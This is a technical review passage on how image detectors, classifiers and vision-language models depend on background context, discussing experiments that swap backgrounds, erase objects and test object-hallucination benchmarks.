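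An image generator can avoid the cut-out edges by painting the new object directly into the photograph. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) starts with 179 street photographs, each with a real object lying in the road, and replaces that object with about 20 strange generated ones in turn. It mainly tests open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt describes instead of a fixed list of classes. With the prompt "object" and a low threshold of 0.1, the detector Grounding DINO missed 25 of the 179 real objects (14%) and 582 of the 3,539 generated ones (16%).

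Mütze and colleagues found that whether a detector missed an object in the road depended less on what the object was than on where it was. They made four sets of generated objects and, for each set, ranked the road photographs by the number of misses. The rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. They then painted objects at random positions on the same roads and found areas where Grounding DINO repeatedly missed them. Such blind spots also appeared when the object was always a robot, and they moved when the researchers changed the prompt or the detector.

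This could be a context effect, since an object's position relative to its surroundings is part of its context, but shadow, contrast or road texture could equally explain it. The experiment provides less evidence about unusual objects in themselves, because nearly everything the generator painted was unusual for a road, and there was no matching set of ordinary objects, such as cars and cyclists, in the same places. The prompt "object" also requires the detector only to find something, not identify it.

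### Replacing the whole background

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested context on a much larger scale. They started with 4,952 COCO photographs and five detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M and three transformer-based designs (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). They counted a detection if its confidence was at least 0.25 and its IoU at least 0.5.

Some of their edits kept the original background and changed the object's place in it. Moving an object and filling the hole it left increased misses of that object by 16.4% on average, with results ranging from no increase for YOLO26M to 41% for Faster R-CNN. The paper's summary table gives this average as −16.4%, but the results for the individual detectors show that the sign is wrong. Rotating or shrinking an object roughly doubled the misses, though those edits change the object's own appearance as well as its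 relation to the scene.

They also kept all the labelled objects in a photograph and replaced everything else with an artificial pattern. The table gives averages over the five detectors. "AP kept" is the average AP on the edited photographs as a share of the AP on the originals.

| New background | AP kept | Change in misses | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | 95% | +13.3% | −41.4% |
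| Smooth gradient | 91% | +19.6% | −36.8% |
| Blurry noise | 82% | +32.4% | −52.2% |

When a solid colour replaced the scene, the detectors lost only 5% of their AP, and YOLO26M improved slightly. This would not have happened if the detectors needed to see a street before reporting a car. However, the photographs still contained the other labelled objects, such as the plate beside a fork or the rider on a snowboard, so the result doesn't show how much the detectors rely on co-occurring objects. Blurry noise harmed detection more than a solid colour did, although it removes no more of the scene, so the additional harm must come from what the noise adds.

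### A score for how well object and scene match

To put objects into real scenes that suit them more or less well, Zlotnikov and colleagues needed a measure of compatibility. They used normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, which compares how often an object and a place occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) ÷ (P(o) × P(p))] ÷ [−log₂ P(o, p)]

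P(o) is the share of all images that contain object o, P(p) is the share that show place p, and P(o, p) is the share that do both. If the object and place are independent, the fraction inside the first logarithm is 1 and the score is 0. A score of +1 means they always occur together, and a score of −1 means they never do.

In the earlier hypothetical kennel example, half of the pictures contained a dog, 47.5% contained a kennel, and 45% contained both. If dogs and kennels appeared independently, 23.75% would contain both. If we treat the kennel as a place, the dog's score with it is log₂(1.89) ÷ 1.15, or +0.80, and its score without a kennel is −0.55. In the actual data, a pizza scores +0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a zen garden.

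The researchers estimated the probabilities by running the detector YOLO-World on about 1.8 million photographs from Places365, a collection sorted into 365 kinds of place, and recording which objects it reported. This is slightly circular, because if YOLO-World reports dogs in empty kennels, those false reports raise the score for dogs and kennels. Scores calculated from each tested detector's own reports correlated with the YOLO-World scores at 0.68 to 0.78, which shows reasonable agreement but doesn't rule out errors that all the detectors share.

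For the main test, the researchers used 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object from one of 30 categories, including dogs, buses and chairs. They placed each object on 30 backgrounds with different scores. The default procedure trims and softens the object's outline, adjusts its brightness by up to 15% to match the new scene, and blurs it slightly, so the object's appearance changes a little along with its background. They also ran a version on all 4,952 photographs, which usually have several objects, and scored one randomly chosen object in each.

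| Detector | AP kept, one object | Change in misses, one object | AP kept, several objects | Change in misses, several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | 75% | +27% |
| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | 79% | +57% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | 78% | +72% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | 75% | +51% |
| YOLO26M | 93% | +159% | 92% | +24% |

The paper's abstract reports that misses increase by up to 227%, but this figure is for photographs with one object. In photographs with several objects, the largest increase is 72%.

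Neither percentage shows how many more objects the detectors missed, since both depend on the number of misses at the start. Suppose a detector at first misses 5 of 100 large, isolated objects and 30 of 100 objects in crowded photographs. A 227% rise in the first number adds about 11 misses, while a 72% rise in the second adds about 22. Something like this probably happened here, because every detector lost more of its AP in the photographs with several objects, even though its misses rose by a smaller percentage.

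### Missing boxes or low confidence?

A detector can miss an object because it scores a well-placed box below the threshold or because it proposes no well-placed box. Lowering the threshold doesn't help in the second case.

Zlotnikov and colleagues separated these by counting the objects that had at least one box with an IoU of 0.5 or more and a score of at least 0.01. They called such a box a candidate. For objects that had a candidate both before and after the edit, they also compared the highest scores. They sorted the edited pictures by NPMI, divided them into fifths and averaged over the detectors:

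| NPMI of object and new scene | Change in share of objects with a candidate | Change in confidence where a candidate remained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the photographs with several objects, for every 100 objects that had a candidate in the original scene, about 78 had one in the least compatible scenes and about 96 in the middle group. These figures show the size of the effect better than the rise in misses does. When a candidate remained, its confidence hardly changed.

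The researchers conclude that an unfamiliar scene mostly stops candidates from forming and has little effect on the scores of those that do form. That probably describes what a user would see, since lowering the threshold recovered only some of the lost objects. It is less certain as an account of what happens inside the network, because a box whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.005 is counted as missing, just like a box that never formed. The confidence column also leaves out every object that lost its candidate, so it covers only the objects least affected by the edit. The two kinds of loss were about equal on plain backgrounds, where candidates were easier to keep. A solid colour removed 2.8% of the candidates and lowered the remaining scores by 3.0%.

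### The same pattern in unedited photographs

Pasting may itself make any object harder to detect. To check this, Zlotnikov and colleagues returned to the original COCO photographs. They used an image classifier to assign each photograph to a kind of place, gave each of 36,335 objects an NPMI score for its actual surroundings, and again divided the objects into fifths.

All five detectors did best in the middle fifth, where object and place occur together about as often as they would by chance. In the least compatible fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower and misses were 29% to 66% higher. The images were unedited, so editing cannot explain the difference.

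This comparison has the same weakness as the one with emergency vehicles, because the fifths contain different objects. An object in an unusual place may also be smaller, further away or partly hidden, and the mix of categories may change from one fifth to the next. The place labels are also uncertain, because a classifier may name a place partly from the objects in it. It might label a photograph of a sofa on a beach as a living room. The check makes a real effect of context more plausible, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

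Performance also fell in the most compatible scenes, in both edited and unedited photographs. In the unedited ones, AP was 6% to 14% lower in the top fifth than in the middle. The kennel calculation would predict the opposite, since the most typical surroundings should give the strongest support. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about lighting, scale and arrangement in familiar scenes, which a pasted object only partly meets. But this doesn't easily explain the drop in unedited photographs. A simpler explanation is the mix of categories. People appear almost everywhere, so their compatibility scores should be near zero, while the top scores go to objects found in only a few places, such as kitchen utensils, which are often small and half hidden.

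### What the swap itself costs

Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the background test with a deliberately meaningless score. It compared the letters in two phrases, such as "a photo of a dog in a kitchen" and "a photo of a dog", and so didn't measure which things occur together. As expected, performance no longer varied with the score, but misses still rose by 40% to 126%. Much of the loss therefore occurs with any change of background, however well the new one matches the object.

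This test does not show that the editing caused the effect, because a scene picked at random usually matches the object poorly. The 40% to 126% may reflect both the damage from cutting and blending and the loss of the original context. A better control would cut out each object and paste it back into its own background by the same procedure, which would keep the damage but restore the context. The researchers varied the blending from raw pasting to heavy smoothing, and the relation between score and performance kept its general shape, so one blending setting is unlikely to have produced the pattern. Pasting itself could still have contributed, since all five versions involved it.

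With a second alternative score, based on how often COCO's captions mention an object and a place together, misses rose by 19% for Faster R-CNN and 23% for RF-DETR but fell by between 2% and 15% for the other three detectors. The paper nevertheless describes the increase in misses as consistent across scores. If some selections of backgrounds can bring misses below their original level, either pasting does little harm or the average depends heavily on which backgrounds are chosen.

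The results for YOLO26M are also inconsistent. The model kept 93% of its AP in the main test, but a version that the team retrained on ordinary COCO photographs kept only 35% under a background swap. That version was the baseline for an experiment that added edited photographs to the training data. The paper does not explain the difference between the two results.

The table of candidates avoids part of this problem. All five fifths went through the same cutting and blending, so shared damage cannot explain the differences between them. The loss was 22.5% of candidates in the least compatible scenes, 9.9% in the most compatible and 3.6% in the middle. A mismatched scene therefore seems to add 13 to 19 percentage points to the loss. This estimate is approximate because only some categories can reach the extreme scores, but it is probably the paper's best figure for the effect of the scene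 itself.

### Scenes with the object removed

All of this concerns missed objects. Testing for the opposite error, such as detecting a dog in an empty kennel, requires typical scenes without the object, and ContextShift excludes the most informative ones. It uses only backgrounds with no detectable objects, so that any detection would belong to a pasted object. If a detector did the filtering, it would have discarded any empty kennel in which it detected a dog. The use of these backgrounds also helps to explain why false positives fell by 33% to 61% in the photographs with one object, since the new scenes contained little to mislabel.

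The grey masks provide a rough test of this kind. When Nemes and Jordan painted out the zebras, Faster R-CNN kept 0.0% of its AP for zebras, and when they painted out the bears, it kept 0.1%. The usual landscape plus a grey animal-shaped patch was not enough to produce correctly placed detections. However, grey patches are unusual in a savannah, so an empty stretch of grass might give a different result.

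In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a YOLOv9 detector trained to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They took 44 test images in which it reported seals with a confidence of at least 0.40, and used an image generator to paint ice or water over the animals. The detector then reported nothing in 36 of the images, but still reported a seal in the other eight.

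Those detections do not seem to have been borderline. The paper gives the mean confidence after removal as 0.108. This is below the threshold, so the mean must count the 36 images without a detection as zero. The mean for the remaining eight would then be about 0.59, compared with 0.70 before the edit.

Some of the eight may have been real seals. The researchers erased only the animals detected above the threshold, so any others stayed in the picture, and removing one seal sometimes raised the detector's confidence in a neighbour. The generator may also have left something that looked like a seal. Eight in 44 is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on phantoms in these images.

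Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also tried to replace the seals with boats and got a convincing boat in 20 images. The detector labelled ten of these boats as seals. The researchers attribute this to similar textures and outlines, which is plausible for small shapes seen from above. The ice could also explain it, if it raised the "seal" score of anything roughly seal-sized. Putting the same boats in a harbour would help to separate these explanations.

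They did move the seals to other backgrounds. Across 660 combinations of 44 images and 15 backgrounds, the detector missed the seals in only 42 (6.4%). Cities and offices caused almost no trouble, although they should have caused the most if the detector had depended on finding ice around a seal. Most misses occurred on beaches (14 of 44 images), among rocks (8) and in winter landscapes (7), where sand, stones or snow sometimes obscured the animal. Clouds and studio backgrounds produced some false detections of seals, though the detector is unlikely to have learned to associate these backgrounds with the animal.

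This detector may be a favourable case, because ice and water also surround the many empty regions in its training photographs. A kennel that appears mainly beside dogs would be a much better clue than ice.

Photographs of bicycles with missing parts can test how detectors use context without any image editing. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021), in *Hallucination In Object Detection*, collected 10,000 photographs of bicycles and marked 22 parts on each, including the likely position of any missing part. They trained three detectors on the parts that were present and counted how often each reported a missing part in its expected place. At an IoU of 0.5, RetinaNet and YOLOv3 reported about 20% of missing parts and Faster R-CNN reported 14%. When a box anywhere in the photograph counted, the figures rose to 79% for RetinaNet, 77% for YOLOv3 and 32% for Faster R-CNN.

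These are the clearest phantoms in the detector experiments here, but the percentages probably overstate the problem. About two fifths of the parts counted as "missing" are covered by something else, sometimes only partly, and a detector that reports a half-covered saddle is right. The counts also appear to include low-confidence boxes, many of which a user's threshold would remove. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet had similar AP, so this standard score gave little indication that RetinaNet reported more than twice as many missing parts when position was ignored.

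We also don't know what produced the phantom parts. The bicycles all stand in a similar pose near the middle of their photographs, so the average positions of the 22 parts form a recognisable bicycle. A detector could report a front wheel because it has detected the frame and handlebars, or because a front wheel is nearly always in that corner of the photograph. Moving the bicycle to one side of the photograph would help distinguish these explanations, but Kayhan and colleagues left the study of context to future work.

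## Experiments that separate object and background in image classifiers

Detector results on edited photographs are hard to interpret because the score depends on the box, the label, the threshold and the other boxes nearby. An image classifier returns one label per picture, so researchers can change the background and count the wrong answers. The results also matter for detectors because many are built from classifiers. Developers take a network already trained to label photographs, often those in ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, and train it further to place boxes. The network keeps any background cues it learned from the first stage when the second begins, though the further training may weaken them.

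Not all of these results carry over to object detection. A classifier never has to locate the object, and it must choose a label for every picture, even an empty scene, for which a detector can return no boxes. A classifier is also marked wrong for answering "canoe" when a picture contains a small dog and a large canoe but the official label is "dog".

### Swapping backgrounds between photographs

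In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) designed the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, and used a program to cut out each object along its outline. To make a background without an object, they covered the object's bounding box with copies of the largest rectangular strip outside it. They then pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class or from a random class.

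Both sets contain the same objects with the same rough edges, on scenes patched in the same way. The difference in accuracy between them, which Xiao and colleagues call the background gap, therefore mostly reflects what the background shows. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard classifier, after training on all of ImageNet or on the nine classes only:

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
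|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random-class background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The ImageNet-trained network lost 13.9 points when the background was replaced with another from the same class, and only 6.0 more when the new background came from a random class. Without the same-class set, the effect of the background would have looked much larger. Some of the 13.9 points may reflect lost context as well as damage from editing, because another photograph of the same class can show a different setting. A dog photographed in a garden, for example, might end up in a living room.

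Xiao and colleagues also conclude that models need the background to classify about 35% of images. They counted the images that a network labelled correctly in the original but incorrectly with a background from a random class. Some of those errors must come from editing the images, so the true share is probably lower.

According to the paper's abstract, more accurate models depend less on backgrounds, but its later analysis finds that they are also better at using them. Both findings hold for the five ImageNet-trained models. From the least accurate model to the most accurate, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 15.7% to 20.6% (guessing would give 11.1%), while the background gap shrank from 13.6 to 7.8 points. In the kennel calculation, the better network gets more evidence from the kennel, but its evidence from the dog improves even more. The gap did not shrink steadily with accuracy,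 since ResNet-50 had the smallest gap but was only the third most accurate.

These models are now old, and the method has since improved. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 classifiers, the newest designed in 2023. They removed objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with a program, checked the results by eye, and pasted other objects into the scenes, making 953,862 pictures.

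They also replaced the choice between a matching and a random background with a scale. A classifier has a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike to it have similar lists. The distance between two classes is

distance = 1 − cos(u₁, u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two lists and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten classifiers. A background takes the class of the object that originally stood in it, so a hen in a scene that once held another bird is a close match, and a hen in a scene that once held a television is a distant one.

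Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models, and was 9 to 19 points lower on the most distant backgrounds than on the closest. CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, showed the same decline. The average fall was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after the researchers adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out. Differences in colour and brightness along the pasted edges explained almost none of the decline. The adjusted fall is therefore better evidence that the scene affects accuracy than any of the detector experiments provide.

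However, the scale reflects what classifiers treat as similar, which may differ from what people find natural. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance with WordNet, a database of word meanings, the curve had a different shape. On a minority of backgrounds, more often man-made ones, accuracy even rose with distance.

They also examined a transformer, ViT-B/16, patch by patch. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the right class but the final label was wrong. A detector might avoid some of these errors, because it labels regions separately. But in most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, few patches pointed to the object at all.

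### The worst background for an object

Average results don't show which backgrounds mislead a classifier most. Xiao and colleagues searched for these backgrounds and found that, for 87.5% of objects, at least one made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's. A single background from an insect photograph caused this error for 52% of the non-insect objects.

The 87.5% is the share of objects that the classifier got wrong on at least one background from another class. The test set had 450 pictures in each of nine classes, so a full search would try 3,600 such backgrounds on each object. Backgrounds that cause errors may therefore be rare, even though most objects have at least one. In the original photographs, Xiao and colleagues found few cases in which the background turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

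Searching separately for each object and model also gives every model a different test. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, looked for one fixed set of difficult object and background combinations. Li cut eight kinds of animal and vehicle from COCO photographs, pasted them onto eight kinds of background, and used 20 classifiers to find the assignment of objects to backgrounds that lowered accuracy most. Li then tested another 20 classifiers on that assignment with new photographs.

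Li first checked the effect of pasting by putting each object back into its own surroundings, a control that ContextShift lacked. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. The remaining 14 of the 20 classifiers had an average accuracy of 50.3% on random assignments and 43.7% on the hardest one.

Most of that 6.6-point drop came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. For the 20 classifiers used to choose the assignment, the same airplanes scored 4 points lower on clouds than on flat grey, 30 points lower on snow, 37 on the sea and 51 on buildings. Clutter is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because although buildings are visually busy, snow is not much busier than clouds.

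No background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points compared with a grey one. The dogs appeared large in the picture, with the longer side of the object's box covering 60% of the picture's width. Any breed counted as correct, and there were only seven other labels besides "dog".

Such differences between classes seem fairly stable across models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds and found that mostly the same classes lost accuracy in each version. One exception was a class whose accuracy fell by about 20% in one version and 80% in another.

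### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched for real photographs that contain a cue but not the object. They found many that ImageNet classifiers mislabel, including photographs of bird feeders with no bird present that are classified as hummingbirds. This is the closest measured equivalent of reporting a dog in an empty kennel.

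They first had to find the cues. A classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of the features in its last layer. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took these weighted features for all its training photographs and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. This splits the score into parts:

score for "hummingbird" = part 1 + part 2 + part 3 + … + constant

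One of these parts had a high value for photographs with a red feeder, which is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures. To see what a part responded to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to raise that part's value. If the result mainly showed something other than the object, and the training photographs and heat maps did too, they marked the part as spurious. They went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and kept 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

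They then ranked nine million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by these parts of the score. For several cues, they looked for pictures that did not contain the object but that four classifiers all labelled as the object. They found 77 pictures wrongly labelled as hummingbirds, many of them showing red flowers, and 179 pictures of graffiti wrongly labelled as freight cars. For feeders, they also searched the photo-sharing site Flickr.

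The classifier used to find the cues was often confident in its mistakes. In the paper's ten examples of false hummingbirds, its confidence was between 0.78 and 0.94, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove none of them. In ten pictures of plants that it labelled "koala", its confidence was between 0.36 and 0.74, and the same threshold would remove three.

This happens partly because the classifiers must choose from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which do not include bird feeders, so "hummingbird" is a sensible guess. But two of the pictures show bees on a feeder, and all four classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", even though "bee" is one of the classes.

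For a larger test, called Spurious ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They kept a photograph only if two people confirmed that it contained the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers gave it the wrong label. The collection cannot show how often classifiers make this error, because it excludes photographs that most of the four labelled correctly.

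The paper reports the area under the curve (AUC) rather than an error rate. AUC is the probability that a random photograph of a real hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a random picture with only the cue. A value of 1 means that the real birds always score higher, and 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the 100 cues, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 after training on the standard ImageNet, so the picture without the object scored higher in about one comparison in five. The model scored 0.910 when it was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version in which bird feeders have their own label. EVA, a very large model from the same period, scored 0.919.

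A classifier with an AUC of 1 can still mistake feeders for hummingbirds. If it scored every feeder 0.6 and every real bird 0.95, it would separate them perfectly, but with a threshold below 0.6 it would label every feeder a hummingbird.

Bersch and colleagues measured the error rate on edited pictures. When they erased the object and showed six classifiers the remaining scene, the classifiers named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The pictures were not selected for having been misclassified. However, the classifiers again had to choose a label, so 13.3% is not an estimate of how often a detector would report an absent object with high confidence.

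### Small objects in the wrong scene

Objects in ImageNet are mostly large and central, and their boxes fill about half the picture on average. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested what happens when they are not. In their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they shrank each object, removed it from its photograph, and pasted the smaller version into the centre or top right corner of either its own background or a random one. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five classifiers they tested, which scored 85.9% on ordinary photographs:

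| Share of the picture | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |

For a central object, a random background lowers accuracy by 12 points at the largest size and 39 at the smallest. Context matters more when the object is small, as with the toothbrushes in COCO. Position matters less than size. Other classifiers did worse, and Hiera labelled only 1.3% of the smallest objects correctly in the corner of a random background.

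The pasted pieces were whole rectangles, however, so each brought some of its old surroundings with it, such as grass that blends into its own lawn but stands out on a beach. When Fatima and colleagues used cut-outs that followed the object's outline, ConvNeXt-Base lost 25 points on random backgrounds at the largest object size and 32 at the smallest, so size made much less difference than it had with rectangles. These cut-outs were often poor for small or thin objects, so neither method fully separates the object from its background.

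In a harder version, nine of the ten object classes were dog breeds, and the scenes came from classes such as canoe, volleyball and bobsled, which ConvNeXt-Base could often identify even after the object was removed. ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy on central objects fell from 83.2% to 45.4% at the largest size and from 57.4% to 8.2% at the smallest.

This result differs from Li's finding that the background hardly affects recognition of dogs, perhaps because Li's dogs were larger and any breed counted as correct. Here the classifier had to name the exact breed, so mistaking one spaniel for another was an error. The filling program also left unmarked objects in place, so when the classifier answered "canoe", there may sometimes have been a real canoe in the picture. Together, the two experiments suggest that classifiers can recognise a large dog on most backgrounds but may misclassify a small one.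 They do not show how often a classifier would fail to recognise a small dog as a dog.

### Photographs of unusual settings

Unedited photographs can also show objects in unusual settings. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow might suggest a snow leopard. Such photographs have no pasted edges, and the object's lighting, shadows and scale match the scene.

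For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) collected about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle by searching the web for phrases such as "car in rain" and "ship on ice". Paid workers then recorded the time of day, weather and location in each picture, and the researchers marked some combinations as uncommon. All eight classifiers did worse in uncommon locations, by 15 points for CLIP and 20 for ResNet-50. Scores fell by 17 to 23 points in uncommon weather and by 0 to 12 at night.

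The 20-point loss for ResNet-50 is more than three times its 6.0-point background gap in "Noise or Signal". Composites may therefore understate the problem, perhaps because a pasted object stays large and clear. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because in real photographs an unusual setting can also affect the object. A car in snow may be half buried, and a plane on water is probably a seaplane, while ImageNet has classes only for airliners and warplanes. Some errors in FOCUS are also arguable, such as the answer "seashore" for a picture taken on open water. Others look like real effects of context, such as ResNet-50 labelling a cat in water "brown bear".

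None of these experiments compares the same model on composites and on matching photographs. One way to do so would be to cut the cars out of the photographs taken in snow and paste one set onto ordinary streets and another back into the snow as a control. If accuracy recovered on the streets, the setting would be causing the errors rather than the condition of the car.

FOCUS is also dated now, but newer models show a similar pattern. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) sorted unedited COCO photographs by the other objects in them, using NPMI, the measure of co-occurrence from ContextShift. A dog with a frisbee is typical, for example, while a dog with a spoon is atypical. They tested detectors, classifiers and models trained on images and text, and every type did worse when the other objects were atypical. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for the detector Co-DINO to 11.0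 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

This is only weak evidence for the expectation that detectors depend less on context, because detection and classification are scored differently and the typical and atypical groups contain different photographs. The gaps were smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and Gairola and colleagues found that more pretraining data did not narrow the gap.

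## Tests of models that answer questions about images

Researchers can test object detection in a vision-language model by showing it a photograph, asking "Is there a tie in the image?", and checking the answer against the photograph's labels. A wrong "yes" is a false positive, which this literature calls a hallucination, and a wrong "no" is a false negative. If a model relies on background cues, its false positives should occur mostly in photographs where the surroundings suggest a tie, and its false negatives mostly where the things that usually appear with a tie are missing.

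Unlike a detector, a model that answers questions about images gets credit for correctly saying that an object is absent. If the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, a model that always gives the same answer gets half of them right, so tests need to count wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers separately.

The format goes back to POPE, a 2023 test that uses 500 COCO photographs. According to *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), POPE's questions fit the scenes, for example by asking about a baseball bat on a baseball field. GPT-5 answers about 89% of them correctly. Later tests use questions for which the scene suggests the wrong answer.

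### Ranking photographs by an object's companions

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, search for background cues automatically. Their method has four steps for each object:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in photographs of the object but are not part of it. More questions to GPT-4 then remove unsuitable candidates, such as "sunlight", which a detector can't put a box around.
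2. The open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 searches every photograph for each remaining candidate. The photograph's score for that candidate is the confidence of the best matching box, or zero if there is none.
3. The researchers rank the photographs by this score and take the 50 or 100 at each end. They ask the vision-language model about the object in three different wordings.
4. They subtract the share of "yes" answers at the bottom of the ranking from the share at the top, and keep the candidate with the largest gap.

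If every photograph contains the object, the gap shows how much more often the model misses it without the cue. If none does, the gap shows how much more often the model reports it because of the cue. The table gives averages over 79 COCO categories for present objects and 76 for absent ones:

| Model | Present object found, with cue | Present object found, without cue | Absent object reported, with cue | Absent object reported, without cue |
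|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

These gaps overstate the effect of the cues, because the last step keeps the largest of many differences and would find one even if no cue had any effect. To estimate the gap expected by chance, the researchers ranked the photographs at random 16 times and kept the largest gap. On COCO, this random baseline was 8 to 11 points for present objects, more than half the gap found with the real cues. The real gaps exceeded the baseline by 6 to 10 points for the four models that had one. Qwen3.5-9B has no baseline, and its gap of 10.5 points is about the size of the other models' random gaps.

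In a second test, Hosseini and colleagues used Spurious ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues' collection of photographs that contain a cue but not the object. GPT-4o-mini reported the absent object in 3.2% of these photographs, and the three older open models did so in 9.5% to 12.5%. On random ImageNet photographs without the object, the rates were 0.3% to 2.2%. The cues were not chosen from these models' own errors, so this test gives better evidence than the first that vision-language models report objects that the scene suggests.

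The paper emphasises a 26-fold increase in GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate on ImageNet, from 0.2% to 5.2%. Even with the cues present, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate of the five models on that dataset. Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, had the lowest rate on COCO but the highest on ImageNet, at 18.8%. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models because they tested each model with its own worst cues.

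### A tie without a suit

Many of the cues are things a person might also expect to find with the object. For traffic lights, the strongest cue was a street sign in all five models, with gaps of 21 to 35 points. For ties, it was a suit in Llama-3.2 (35 points) and a lapel pin or pocket square in the others (18 to 33 points). Zebras and giraffes had gaps of 3 points at most. This fits the grey-paint experiment, where painting out other things hardly affected zebra detection.

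For dogs, the strongest cue in all five models was a collar, with gaps of 14 to 30 points. But a collar is easiest to see on a dog that is large, close and unobstructed, and a lapel pin is visible only in a fairly close photograph. The ranking doesn't control for the size of the object, so some of these gaps may come from size rather than from the companion.

Errors by OWLv2 seem to matter less, although it may use background cues itself. Human annotators checked a set of COCO photographs and agreed with OWLv2 in 93% of them about whether the cue was present. For 20 pairs of object and cue, the gaps based on the annotators' labels almost matched those based on OWLv2's.

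A conference poster by Hosseini and colleagues shows some of the objects missed by GPT-4o, the larger relative of GPT-4o-mini. In one example, GPT-4o was asked about a tie in a photograph without a suit. It replied that there was no tie, but also that the picture showed "a collection of ties". The model had evidently recognised the ties, so poor vision doesn't explain this answer. In another example, the picture had a traffic light but no street sign. GPT-4o was asked whether a traffic light was visible outside a window and replied that it couldn't see one. This may be an ordinary failure to find a small object. The poster shows selected failures, so it doesn't measure how common the error is.

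### Questions that conflict with the scene

ORIC uses ordinary COCO photographs and chooses which objects to ask about. To create a question whose answer is "yes", the researchers divide the labelled objects in a photograph into a larger and a smaller half by area. They give GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects and ask whether one of the smaller ones is likely to be there. If GPT-5 guesses "no", the smaller object becomes a candidate for a question.

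To write a question whose answer is "no", the researchers find another photograph that closely resembles the original. They use CLIP to score how well the name of each object missing from the original matches this second photograph, then ask about the objects with the highest scores. A rural scene with a cow might produce the question "Is there a sheep in the image?"

The benchmark has 1,000 questions of each kind. Li and colleagues tested 18 vision-language models and two open-vocabulary detectors, counting any detection with a confidence of at least 0.25 as a "yes". These are some of the results:

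| Model | Correct on POPE | Correct on ORIC | Present objects missed on ORIC | Absent objects reported on ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 78.8% | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0% | 79.6% | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7% | 77.0% | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 88.1% | 74.6% | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 86.6% | 72.3% | 36.9% | 18.6% |
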